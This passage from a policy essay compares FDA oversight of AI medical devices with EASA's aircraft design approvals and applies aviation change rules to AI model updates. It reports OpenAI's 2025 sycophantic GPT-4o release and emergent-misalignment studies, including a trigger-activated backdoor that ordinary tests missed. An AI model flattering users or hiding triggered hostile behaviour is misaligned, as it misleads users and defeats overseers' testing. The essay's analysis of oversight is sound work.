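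The FDA is considering a different way of examining the product, loosely based on how physicians are trained and evaluated, rather than relying more heavily on an appraisal of the company. The maker would first test the device against benchmarks outside clinical use, then confirm its performance clinically before it reached patients.

The FDA would evaluate "the final user-facing device", set up as the maker intends people to use it, not the underlying AI model alone. This matters because a medical product may run on another company's general-purpose model, and the discussion paper lists limited visibility into such models as a risk. If a startup built a symptom checker on a well-known chatbot model, the model developer's reputation would not be enough to show that the symptom checker was safe, and the FDA would look at how the whole product performed, including the startup's own instructions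 and safeguards.

A medical license is a form of trust in the doctor, whose diagnoses are not each reviewed in advance. In the FDA's comparison with physicians, the device takes the doctor's place, so the company that makes it would not earn a similar license for its next product.

The paper also suggests a new way to sort products by risk, using two scales. One runs from software that only provides information to software that acts on its own, for example by prescribing medication. The other measures how serious the consequences could be. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that software for patients may need stricter controls than software for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognize a mistake.

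At least one idea from the precertification plan remains under discussion. According to Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release and rely more on monitoring afterward. The difficulty of finding measures of health benefits during the pilot is a reason for caution, since monitoring can make up for weaker evidence before release only if it can detect whether patients are better or worse off.

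These are still only ideas. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page that accompanies the paper, says the paper is neither draft guidance nor a proposal to change policy. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers, the issue over which the pilot failed. Comments were due October 19, 2026, and a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance.

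The FDA has little direct experience with generative AI. It has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices but apparently no generative ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. In March 2026 it gave a "breakthrough" designation to RecovryAI's generative AI application for patients, but this does not authorize the company to sell it. For more conventional AI, the FDA has continued to review individual products. In 2026 it refused a petition from Harrison.ai, which makes software for reading medical scans, to exempt some radiology products from premarket review.

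## What a European aircraft designer must show to be approved

European aviation law sets the requirements for design companies in advance, whereas the FDA began appraising companies before it had decided what to require of them. The European requirements are in Subpart J of Part 21, the European Union's rules for designing and producing aircraft. Any company that meets them is entitled to a design organisation approval, which EASA has issued since at least 2004.

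### Applying for an approval

A company generally needs an approval before it can obtain a type certificate for a new aircraft or engine, or a supplemental type certificate, which covers a major change to an existing design. It also needs one to design major repairs. Companies that design only minor changes and repairs may also apply so that they can approve this work themselves. Some simpler products are exempt, including piston engines, balloons and most aeroplanes weighing up to 2,000 kilograms, according to EASA's answers to common questions.

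Some exempt designers use what EASA calls alternative procedures. They write a manual for their particular projects and follow much the same practices as an approved company, but EASA sets no requirements for the organization itself. EASA's *21.A.11 Scope* describes this as a possible first stage toward full approval.

To apply for full approval, a company sends EASA an outline of how it works and the terms of approval it wants. It must also write a handbook explaining who is responsible for what, how the company shows that its designs meet the rules, how it controls subcontractors, and how it collects reports of problems from aircraft in service. The head of the design organization signs a statement that staff must follow the handbook and that EASA may limit, suspend or revoke the approval if the company fails to meet its obligations.

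An EASA team reviews the company's processes, first in outline and then in detail. It interviews managers and engineers and audits the company's premises at least once. Meanwhile, the company trains its staff, audits itself and prepares sample certification projects. These samples let EASA see the company's procedures in use before relying on them. This partly solves a problem the FDA had with newcomers, whose procedures had never produced a medical product.

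EASA issues the approval only after the company has corrected every breach of the rules that the team finds. EASA estimates that the investigation takes about a year and a half on average. That is far longer than the FDA's appraisals, but EASA's estimate can include the time a company spends writing its handbook.

### What the approval covers

The terms of the approval define the kinds of design work the company may do and the categories of product it may work on, such as large aeroplanes or small rotorcraft. For companies that hold or are seeking type certificates, the terms also list the individual products, according to EASA's *Design Organisations Approvals*. The limits can be detailed. EASA's *Terms of Approval 21J.304* (2021), issued to the Portuguese company OGMA, specify for each category of product whether wings, landing gear, engine mounts and other areas are within the company's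 scope.

Even closely related work can fall outside the terms of a company's approval. A company approved for helicopter avionics and electrical systems must apply for an extension before it designs changes that affect night vision equipment. EASA then examines whether the company has the knowledge and experience for that work.

The approval also depends on the company staying much as it was when EASA examined it. Otherwise, a company could earn its approval with one group of engineers and use it with another. EASA must agree in advance to any significant change in how the company manages design, such as moving to new premises, replacing the head of the design organization, altering the procedure for classifying design changes as major or minor, or substantially reducing the number or experience of staff. A new owner can keep the approval only if the organization remains effectively unchanged.

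### Who checks what inside the company

Point 21.A.239 of Part 21 requires a design management system, which combines several kinds of checking under one accountable manager, the head of the design organization. These checks overlap a little, but each can catch problems the others would probably miss. Suppose a company is designing a new mounting for a heavy oven in an airliner's galley.

The design assurance element covers the planned work of designing the mounting and showing that it meets the rules. Within it, an airworthiness office keeps a checklist of every applicable requirement and makes sure the company has a document addressing each one. If nobody has tested whether the new material burns, the office should notice that the flammability report is missing. Someone checking only the existing reports might not.

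Independent verification is meant to catch mistakes within those documents. A compliance verification engineer, who must not have created the evidence, reads each report and signs it if it shows what it is supposed to show. The engineer might notice that the stress calculation used the weight of an empty oven. The airworthiness office could easily miss this, since the checklist would still be complete with the wrong weight in the report.

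Independent monitoring staff audit the company's procedures and how well people follow them, rather than the mounting itself. They are not allowed to audit work they take part in. For example, they might find that one verification engineer signed 60 reports in an afternoon. Each report might look fine on its own, so the problem would appear only when someone compared the signatures across projects.

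Under the safety management element, the company looks for hazards that can exist even when everyone has followed the rules. For example, cabin crew might report that they often leave the oven's latch half closed, or a manager might realize that merging two teams will drive away the only engineers who understand an old set of load data. EASA expects companies to encourage such reports by not using them to blame people for honest mistakes. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/201* (2022) added this element to the older ones, with effect from March 2023, to align European rules with international safety management standards.

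The accountable manager matters when fixing a problem costs money. If the monitoring staff report that the company has too few verification engineers, someone must have the authority to hire more or slow the work down. If the head doesn't control the budget, a senior company manager must also sign the statement in the handbook. The head or an authorized representative also signs the final declaration that a design complies, so the signer can't easily claim later that compliance was someone else's job.

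All of these people work for the company or under contract to it. The rules separate them by task and by reporting line, and bar the chief of monitoring from also running the airworthiness office, but the same commercial pressure can affect them all. They may also share a mistaken belief. If everyone in the company misunderstands how a new material ages, the verification engineer will probably approve the designer's wrong assumption. EASA therefore needs a way to decide which parts of a design to check for itself.

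### How a good record reduces EASA's review

When a company applies for a type certificate or a major change, it divides its planned evidence into items that EASA can consider separately and proposes how closely EASA should examine each one. EASA then decides how closely to examine them, based on factors it must consider under point 21.B.100. The guidance in EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications* gives a three-step procedure for applying those factors.

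EASA first estimates how likely it is that the company has failed to meet a requirement without noticing. It considers whether the item is novel or complex, and how well the company has performed in that area. An item counts as novel if it is new to the company, even when competitors have used the same technology for years. It may also be novel because the company is replacing a physical test with a simulation, or has lost the know-how from an earlier project. An item is complex if it is, for example, a test whose results need a lot of interpretation or an analysis that depends heavily on its assumptions.

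EASA judges a company's past performance from audits, earlier projects and the opening phase of the current one. It aims to rate each technical discipline separately, and it shares its ratings with the company. It classes a new organization as "unknown", which it treats the same as a low rating.

In the second step, EASA asks how much harm an unnoticed failure could do. An item is critical if, for example, the failure of a part could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, or if the change appreciably affects the pilots' displays, controls or alerts. The answers place the item in one of four risk classes:

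| Company's past performance | Neither novel nor complex | Novel or complex | Both novel and complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Class 1, critical or not | Class 2 if critical, otherwise 1 | Class 3 if critical, otherwise 2 |
| Medium | Class 2 if critical, otherwise 1 | Class 3 if critical, otherwise 2 | Class 4 if critical, otherwise 3 |
| Low or unknown | Class 3 if critical, otherwise 2 | Class 4 if critical, otherwise 3 | Class 4 if critical, otherwise 3 |

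The third step sets how much EASA checks. In Class 1, EASA does not verify the company's evidence for the item. In Class 2, it typically reviews a small part of the data and may attend a few tests. In Class 3, it reviews a large amount of data and attends some tests. In Class 4, it also examines the interpretation of test results in detail and takes part in many of the tests and audits.

A few matters always involve EASA, including new flight manuals and the airworthiness limitations, which set how long parts may stay in service and how often operators must inspect them. EASA may also look at any of the company's data, whatever the class.

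A good record makes the most difference for routine work. If a critical item is neither novel nor complex, a highly rated company gets Class 1 and an unknown company gets Class 3. If the item is both novel and complex, the highly rated company still gets Class 3, only one class below everyone else. This seems right, because a company's record is weaker evidence about work the company hasn't done before. It also fits the FDA's finding that reviews of individual products were particularly valuable for novel devices.

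### A change to the flight controls

Suppose an approved company changes an airliner's software so that the aircraft responds more gently to the pilot during landing. The project includes evidence that the aircraft still handles well.

EASA's *Certification Memorandum* (2024) gives more specific guidance for each technical field. It classes an item as critical if the item changes how the aircraft handles, including through its flight control functions. In this example, the item is also complex, because part of the evidence is test pilots' judgment, but it is not novel, because the company has made similar changes before and proved them the same way.

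For the same change to the same aircraft, the item's class depends on the company's rating. If the rating is high, the item falls into Class 2. An EASA test pilot, a flight test engineer or both will carry out a small, agreed number of the planned flight tests, concentrating on the most demanding, and EASA will review the main test plans. If the rating is medium, the item falls into Class 3, and EASA will carry out more of the tests and review some of the reports. If the rating is unknown, the item falls into Class 4, and EASA will carry out a large number of the tests.

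If the highly rated company wants to replace some of the flights with a simulation method it has never used for this purpose, the item becomes novel as well as complex and moves up to Class 3. The company's record still helps, but it doesn't outweigh the uncertainty about the new method. A routine, non-critical bracket in the same project stays in Class 1, and EASA leaves it to the company.

EASA's flight specialists usually take no part in tests that check whether a change in one area has caused problems in another. The company still runs these tests as part of its program, and EASA relies on it to run them properly. This takes considerable trust for software, where changes often have side effects.

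### How precise the procedure is

This is probably the clearest existing rule for giving a trusted company's products less review. It specifies what the company gains from a good record and limits that gain when the work is new or dangerous. The FDA's two levels were much cruder, because a Level 2 company kept its advantage no matter how unfamiliar its next product was.

Still, the procedure involves a lot of judgment. The guidance explains where performance data come from but not how good a record must be to count as "high". It describes the amount of checking in words such as "small" and "large", and EASA may move an item up or down a class if it records its reasons. In a consultation comment on the draft of the more specific guidance, recorded in EASA's *Proposed CM-21.A/21.B-001 Issue 01*, Dassault Aviation objected that there were too many risk classes and that choosing between some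 of them, such as 3 and 4, would be subjective. The objection was reasonable, because EASA typically reviews "a large amount of compliance data" in both class 3 and class 4, but the guidance still has four classes.

The procedure also estimates the chance that a company has missed a requirement, which is different from the chance that an aircraft is unsafe. A company with an excellent record of meeting the rules will get little scrutiny on routine items even if the rules do not cover a danger.

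Because EASA checks the best companies least, it could fail to notice when one of them gets worse. It deals with this partly by sampling finished project files during its regular surveillance, including files for items it did not check at the time.

### Surveillance after approval

A design organisation approval has no expiry date, but EASA must keep checking that the company still qualifies. EASA's *21.B.430 Initial certification procedure* sets a cycle, normally of at most 24 months, in which EASA covers the whole organisation and carries out at least one on-site audit. In each cycle, EASA examines the company's processes and a sample of its designs, and meets the head of the design organisation. It may also make unannounced visits.

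EASA can extend the cycle from 24 months to 36 if, over the previous 24 months, the company has managed its safety risks well, controlled changes to its organization, received no findings of the most serious class and corrected all its problems on time. The maximum is 48 months, for companies that also report continuously to EASA on their safety and compliance. EASA reviews the schedule every year and can shorten the cycle if a company's performance declines. Even a 24-month cycle suits products that change slowly. At Anthropic's 2026 pace, an AI developer would launch about 30 models in that time.

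When EASA discovers a breach, it issues a finding at one of two levels. A level 1 finding is for a breach that could lead to further, uncontrolled breaches and a potentially unsafe condition. EASA also issues one if the company falsifies documents, uses its approval fraudulently, fails to appoint a head of design, or refuses access to its premises after two written requests. The company has at most 21 working days to correct a level 1 problem. Any other breach leads to a level 2 finding, which has an initial limit of three months. EASA can extend that limit if it has agreed to a correction plan. The company must also work out why the breach happened, so that it doesn't fix only the example the auditors found.

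Suppose auditors find that an engineer has verified several of her own stress reports. If the parts could be unsafe, this would probably be a level 1 finding, and the company would have about a month to recheck the reports and keep it from happening again. A missing training record would more likely be level 2, but if the company ignored it past the deadline, EASA would have to raise the finding to level 1. A company that doesn't correct a level 1 finding in time faces immediate limits on its work, and EASA can limit, suspend or revoke its approval.

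### How often companies lose their approval

EASA's overview of the program doesn't give the number of approvals in force, but the certificate numbers allow a rough estimate. They had reached at least 812 by April 2023. EASA didn't issue the approvals in numerical order, so some numbers may belong to applications that failed. Allowing for those and for approvals that have since ended, several hundred are probably still in force.

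EASA rarely revokes an approval. Its *List of Cancelled DOA Organisations* (2026) contains 190 approvals that ended between July 2010 and March 2026. Companies surrendered 102, and another 72 ended on January 1, 2021, because of Brexit. EASA revoked the other 16, or about one a year.

The list gives no reasons, and a revocation doesn't necessarily mean a company was unsafe. EASA's *List of Cancelled ADOA Organisations* (2025), which covers designers using alternative procedures, attributes one revocation to the company having ceased to exist. Surrenders are also hard to interpret, because a company in trouble may give up its approval before EASA takes it away. Piaggio Aviation surrendered its approval in August 2025, after nearly four years of suspension. The low number of revocations could mean that approved companies are mostly competent, that EASA is reluctant to act, or that the worst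 companies surrender their approvals voluntarily.

EASA's *List of Suspended DOA Organisations* (2025) named nine companies in September 2025, two of which had lost only some of their privileges. Some suspensions had nothing to do with the quality of a company's work. EASA suspended every design approval held by an organization in Russia, and the list includes one of these organizations, S7 Engineering, suspended in March 2022.

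Four of the nine suspensions date from Monday, March 10, 2025. Companies that already held an approval had until Friday, March 7, to correct any findings about the new safety management requirements, and the law required EASA to revoke, limit or suspend the approvals of those that missed the deadline. The timing suggests that EASA enforced the deadline at once, including against Airbus Helicopters Romania, part of one of Europe's largest aerospace groups. If so, these companies lost privileges because of how they managed safety, and EASA did not have to show that any particular aircraft was dangerous.

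### A new aircraft still needs its own certificate

The approval gives a company privileges for certain changes and repairs, but only EASA can issue the type certificate for a new type of aircraft, even if the company has the best rating.

EASA first decides which requirements the new design must meet. It starts with its published specifications for that kind of aircraft and adds special conditions if the design has unusual features that the specifications don't adequately cover. The company then has to show, with analyses, ground tests and flight tests, that the design meets each requirement. If a company with 30 years of experience in conventional airliners designed one that ran on hydrogen, EASA could write new requirements for storing the fuel. The company would need new evidence that the design met them, because its record would not count as proof that the tanks were safe.

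EASA is stricter here than the FDA planned to be with its "no review" products. Under European rules, a new airliner must be reviewed however well its designer has performed.

EASA can issue a type certificate without checking all the evidence itself. For Class 1 items, it accepts the company's documents without verifying them. The company must still have the product evidence, and an engineer who did not produce it must sign it, but EASA may never read it.

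## Which changes an approved company may release on its own authority

Once EASA has certified an aircraft, an approved company can make many changes to it without asking EASA. Whether it must ask depends first on whether the change is minor or major. Under point 21.A.91 of Part 21, a minor change has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's mass, balance, strength, reliability, operation or environmental characteristics, or on anything else that affects its airworthiness. Every other change is major. Because the test is a change's effect rather than its size, changing a few lines of software can be major.

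Because "appreciable" is vague, EASA's *21.A.90A Scope* lists conditions that normally make a change major:

- It requires an adjustment to the set of requirements that EASA certified the aircraft against.
- It relies on a new interpretation of those requirements.
- The company wants to prove its safety with a method that EASA has not accepted for that kind of change.
- It needs a considerable amount of new evidence, or a considerable reassessment of the old evidence.
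- It alters the airworthiness limitations or the operating limitations.
- An airworthiness directive, which is a mandatory safety order, requires it.
- It introduces or affects a function whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

Several of these conditions concern the evidence rather than the aircraft. A company that is confident a change is harmless may still have to class it as major because it wants to prove this in a new way. Sofema Aviation Services (2022), a training company, adds that the classification should depend on the worst that could happen if the change did not comply with the rules, so the company can't call a change minor just because it expects the design to comply.

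### A minor change and a major one

Suppose an airliner's flight manual limits its takeoff weight to 70 tonnes, but EASA has certified the aircraft's structure, performance and noise for up to 73. If the company wants to raise the limit to 72 tonnes without altering the aircraft, EASA treats the revision as minor because it has already certified the aircraft for that weight. Raising the limit to 75 tonnes would be a major change, because the company would need new evidence that the aircraft was safe at that weight.

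EASA gives a new connection between a closed network and a more open one as an example of a major change, because an attacker might use the open network to reach the closed one. A data link between the airliner's control systems and the airline's own information network would be such a connection, even if it carried only a few readings and the control systems worked exactly as before. EASA makes an exception for a one-way link out of the closed network, if the company has verified that no known attack can reverse it.

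EASA applies similar reasoning to software. It normally classifies a change to the code of the most critical programs as major. One exception is a change that only varies a parameter within a range the company has already verified. As with the takeoff weight, the existing evidence covers the new setting.

### Who signs, and what EASA sees afterward

EASA's *21.A.231 Scope* sets out the company's privileges under point 21.A.263(c). One lets the company classify changes, and another lets it approve minor ones. EASA requires a company to hold both for the relevant area of design before it can process and approve minor changes itself.

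A signatory from the company's airworthiness office must accept each classification. The company names its signatories in advance, along with the products they may sign for. It records every classification and explains any that is not straightforward. If a minor change needs new evidence, a verification engineer checks that evidence under the company's design management system, and an authorized signatory then approves the change. The approval document describes the design before and after the change, the requirements that apply, and any effect on the aircraft's limitations. If the change needs no new evidence, a simpler record is enough.

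The company must keep its classification records where EASA can easily check a sample, but EASA does not approve these files individually. It may therefore first learn of a particular minor change months after its release, or never.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019) extended the privileges to certain major changes, with the stated aim of reducing administrative work. To limit the risk, the European Commission restricted the new privilege to changes of limited novelty, and to companies that had performed well on similar changes while EASA was involved.

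To get this privilege, a company proposes a list of the kinds of major change it wants to approve, and EASA must agree to it. For each kind, the company must point to earlier projects of its own that EASA approved. The design, installation and operation must be basically the same as in those projects, and the company must prove compliance in the same way against the same requirements. EASA must also have rated the company's performance as medium or high in at least the latest project. Some changes are ineligible however good the company's record is, including those that need a special condition and those that affect certain parts whose failure alone could be catastrophic. The company regularly sends EASA a summary of the major changes it has approved.

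For example, a company might have installed the same satellite antenna on several versions of an airliner, with EASA approving each installation. It could then ask to approve further installations itself. If it later wanted a different kind of mounting, it would probably need EASA's approval again.

### The company applies the label it benefits from

Classification is the critical step, because EASA may never see a serious change that the company labels minor. The company also has a reason to prefer that label, since it then doesn't have to apply to EASA and wait for an answer.

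EASA tries to counter this incentive. A company that is unsure about a classification should consult EASA. If the conditions point to "major" and the company thinks that is unreasonable, it can ask for a lower classification, but EASA has to take responsibility for that decision. These rules work best when the company knows that a case is borderline, and help much less when nobody there has noticed an effect of the change. The signatory relies largely on the designers' description of the change, and an auditor who later reads the file may find a sensible argument based on an incomplete description.

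Small changes can also add up. Suppose a company treats a 2 percent loss of some safety margin as appreciable, and makes six updates that each reduce the margin by 1.5 percent. Each update is minor compared with the previous version, but together they reduce the margin by almost 9 percent. EASA expects a company's procedure to address cases where several earlier changes affect the same area. To catch this, the company would have to compare each new version with the one EASA certified as well as with the latest one. A single change can also grow after its first assessment, as Boeing's MCAS flight-control software did on the 737 MAX.

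### Approving a list of changes in advance

The FDA also lets companies release some significant changes without a new review, but only if it has already approved those changes in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The maker submits this plan along with the device.

In December 2022, three months after the FDA closed its precertification pilot, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a device maker does not need a new submission for a change that is consistent with its authorized change control plan. The FDA's current guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assess their effects.

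The methods have to include criteria that the maker sets before developing an update and that the update must meet. According to the 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance, a maker whose update fails to meet those criteria has deviated from the plan and will probably need a new submission. If the maker releases the update anyway, the FDA can seek to have the product seized or ask a court for an injunction. A plan can cover changes the software makes by retraining itself as well as changes engineers make by hand.

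Section 515C also guards against gradual drift from one device to the next. If a maker's 510(k) submission relies on an older device that has changed under a plan, the maker must compare its new device with the version that existed before those changes. Otherwise, the maker could compare it with a version that the FDA had never examined.

Even with a plan, the FDA still has to trust the company, because the company runs the tests and decides whether the update has passed. The FDA therefore also considers the company's quality system. For the riskiest devices, it must refuse a plan if the manufacturing methods or controls don't meet its quality rules.

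### An update made under a plan

IMVARIA's Fibresolve software analyzes chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorized the first version together with a plan. For the second version, the company added another neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When this information is missing, the software uses the first version.

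*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study co-written by IMVARIA staff, tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan required the new version to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without it that it correctly clears). It also had to pass a statistical test showing that it was no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old version on either measure.

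Sensitivity rose from 41.0 to 44.6 percent, as the new version identified 37 of the 83 sick patients instead of 34. Specificity rose from 86.6 to 88.0 percent. These differences were too small to show that the new version was better, but the test ruled out a loss of 10 percentage points.

A second neural network with new inputs would surely be a major change under aviation's test. IMVARIA could release it because the FDA had already agreed to this kind of addition and to how it would be tested. The 10-point margin is fairly generous, and a company could in principle lose a few points with each of several updates. Every version has to meet the original targets, though, which limits the total loss.

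Few makers use predetermined change control plans so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 had one, or 5.4 percent. Only 83 percent of those plans reported a protocol for making the changes. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the researchers could not identify what kept makers from using the plans.

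Predetermined change control plans are becoming more common in radiology, which accounts for most AI devices. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 34 radiology devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or a drop in performance that would trigger retraining. The full plans may include these details, but outsiders can't check.

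### Trusting the company or approving the change

A privilege for minor changes depends on trust in the company, which can use it for changes nobody had thought of when EASA granted the approval. A PCCP depends much more on what the FDA knows about a particular change, so it is safer for significant updates but much less flexible. IMVARIA's success with Fibresolve would not let it skip a review if it wanted to detect a different lung disease. Europe's privilege for certain major changes combines the two approaches by requiring both a good record and a list of familiar changes.

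In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition from Harrison.ai. The company had proposed that makers of certain radiology software who already held a 510(k) clearance could expand what their products did without a new one, as long as they met requirements for monitoring, transparency and training. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes the agency's reply that a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in the processes behind the device it already sells, let alone those that future devices would need. The FDA suggested that makers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) to achieve some of the petition's aims.

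The agency also had some evidence. Over several years, it had put every 510(k) submission for one type of device on hold, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. In many cases the maker already had an authorization for similar software. Harrison.ai argues instead in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that when every submission has problems, the FDA should reconsider what evidence it demands. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it could be right. Either way, an earlier clearance did not predict that a maker's next submission would satisfy the FDA.

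The refusal of Harrison.ai's proposal leaves open whether a proper appraisal of a company could justify more trust. Under the proposal, a past clearance would have counted as a sign of competence, whereas EASA examines a company for over a year before granting it any privileges.

The European Union's AI Act also allows changes agreed in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification to a medical AI system requires a new conformity assessment, unless the provider defined and documented the change during the first assessment. But the Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be.

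### Three AI updates under the aviation test

Applying the aviation test to a general-purpose AI model would mean replacing "airworthiness" with something like "safety", and there is no agreed set of requirements to certify a model against. Lawmakers find it hard even to define what counts as a new model. Still, EASA's conditions are useful for deciding whether a company could release some common updates on its own authority.

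A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. Editing it is like changing a setting, because the model itself stays the same. Correcting a date would almost certainly be minor, but an instruction to be more encouraging, or to refuse fewer requests about chemistry, could affect every conversation. EASA's exception for parameters doesn't help much here. If engineers have tested a valve at 20 and 80 percent open, they may have good reason to expect it to work at 50, but two tested prompts don't define a range that a third could fall within. A change to the instructions about behavior should therefore count as major unless tests of the new prompt show otherwise.

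**A narrow fine-tune.** Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small set of examples for a particular job, such as 5,000 examples of good tax advice. This training changes the numbers inside the model that determine all its answers, including those unrelated to tax. Under EASA's software rule, it looks like a change to critical code, with no verified range to justify an exception, so it would start as a major change, however modest its purpose.

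**Added tools or computing time.** Giving a model access to email or a user's files is a major change, much like connecting the airliner's control systems to an open network. Even if the model is the same, it can now do more damage, and outsiders can try to manipulate it through the messages it reads. Letting the model use more computing time on each answer is easier to classify because time can be measured. If the developer has tested the model at up to an hour per task, raising the usual limit from 10 minutes to 30 could be minor. Raising it to 10 hours would not be, since the model might succeed at tasks it failed in every earlier test.

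On this reading, an approved AI developer could make fewer changes on its own than an aircraft designer can. Many routine updates would count as major, so a regulator would again have to review most releases. A developer might reasonably object that most of these updates turn out to be harmless, but it is hard to know in advance which ones will.

### The update that OpenAI expected to be subtle

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

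OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including one that used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra training signal. The company believed that together the changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is the problem of small changes adding up, but within a single release.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy among its release tests, and it released the update because of the positive results.

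OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving unacceptably, and that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The Sunday edit is good evidence that changing a system prompt can have a noticeable effect.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. In aviation terms, it had treated a major change as minor. Nothing in its account suggests bad faith. OpenAI followed its review process, but the process did not measure what had changed, and the company gave too little weight to the people who had noticed the change. It said afterward that it would treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a release, even when the metrics looked good.

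### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, all about code, in which an assistant wrote programs with security flaws without telling the user. They then asked the model open questions on unrelated subjects. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a broader set of questions, the trained model gave such answers much less often.

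The researchers also trained a model on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This model did not develop the broader problem. The two sets of code were very similar, so a reviewer who looked only at the programs could have missed the important difference, which was in the users' requests.

In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. It then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions when the trigger was present but behaved normally without it, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem.

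In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same kind of effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. The effect appeared even when they trained only a tiny add-on to a model with 14 billion parameters, so the number of parameters changed is a poor guide to whether an update is minor.

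These researchers used deliberately bad examples, which a careful developer would not train a product on. Good examples are probably much safer, but Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that training on ordinary, well-intentioned data also made models more willing to answer harmful requests, although to a lesser extent. The experiments show that a developer can't use an update's purpose or size to rule out wide effects, though they don't show that most fine-tunes have such effects.

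### Sorting updates by their measured effect

A developer could reply that it can measure an update's effects instead of predicting them. It could run the old and new versions through the same tests and class the update as minor if nothing important had changed. This would fit point 21.A.91 well, since the aviation rule also classifies changes by their effects. AI developers can run thousands of tests overnight, which aircraft designers can't do with flights. This approach would also let developers release harmless fine-tunes without a review.

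Such a rule would require testing much more than what the update was meant to improve. The tax model would need tests of its medical advice, its willingness to help with cyberattacks and its honesty under pressure. Fibresolve is easier to check because it does one job, and two numbers describe most of its performance. A general-purpose model has no similar short list of measures. The GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's tests, so a rule based on those tests would have classed it as minor. OpenAI could add a test for sycophancy once it knew about the problem, but nobody may have thought to measure the next unwanted effect.

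Rare behavior takes many trials to detect. If a model shows no harmful behavior in 3,000 independent trials, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, a problem that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would occur 1,000 times a day. These figures assume that the test questions resemble what users ask, and the tests can't detect harmful behavior if they never include its trigger.

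A large set of tests also produces false alarms. If a developer compares two identical versions on 200 measures, and each comparison has a 5 percent chance of showing a difference by luck, about ten measures will appear to have changed. The developer would have to set its thresholds before testing and repeat the tests that fail. If it set the thresholds afterward, it could dismiss a real problem as a false alarm.

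The developer should compare each new version with the last one the regulator examined, because comparing it with last week's version could miss a slow decline. Fixed minimum scores, like Fibresolve's original targets, would add some protection. For dangerous abilities, the developer would also need maximum scores and would have to test the model with the tools and computing time that users will have. Someone outside the company should also keep some tests secret from the developer, so that it can't train its models to pass them.

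Measurements of this kind could support a useful privilege for limited changes, such as a longer time limit within a tested range or a fine-tune under a plan that the regulator has approved. They would provide weaker support for changes to a model's general behavior, where the developer is less sure what to look for. For those changes, it would make sense to borrow EASA's rule about doubt and send an update to the regulator whenever an expert tester is uneasy about it, even if every score is good.

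Repairs need a faster route. If OpenAI had needed a regulator's permission to edit its system prompt on that Sunday night, people would have kept using the faulty version while it waited. EASA can agree to treat a simple design change as minor when it plans to make that change mandatory for safety reasons. An AI regulator could similarly let developers restore an earlier approved version at any time, as long as they report it promptly. An emergency edit to the prompt is riskier because it creates a version that nobody has fully tested, so the regulator might allow it only until the earlier version is back in service.

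## Delegation to aircraft makers in the United States and the Boeing 737 MAX

American aircraft makers do much of their certification work in the government's name, whereas an approved European company approves minor changes in its own name. Under the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program, a company sets up a unit of its own employees who inspect parts, approve designs, witness tests and issue certificates on the agency's behalf. The company pays and manages these employees, but their findings count as the FAA's.

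The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented test of this arrangement. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. The FAA had certified the model without properly understanding the flight-control function that contributed to both crashes.

### Working for Boeing and for the FAA

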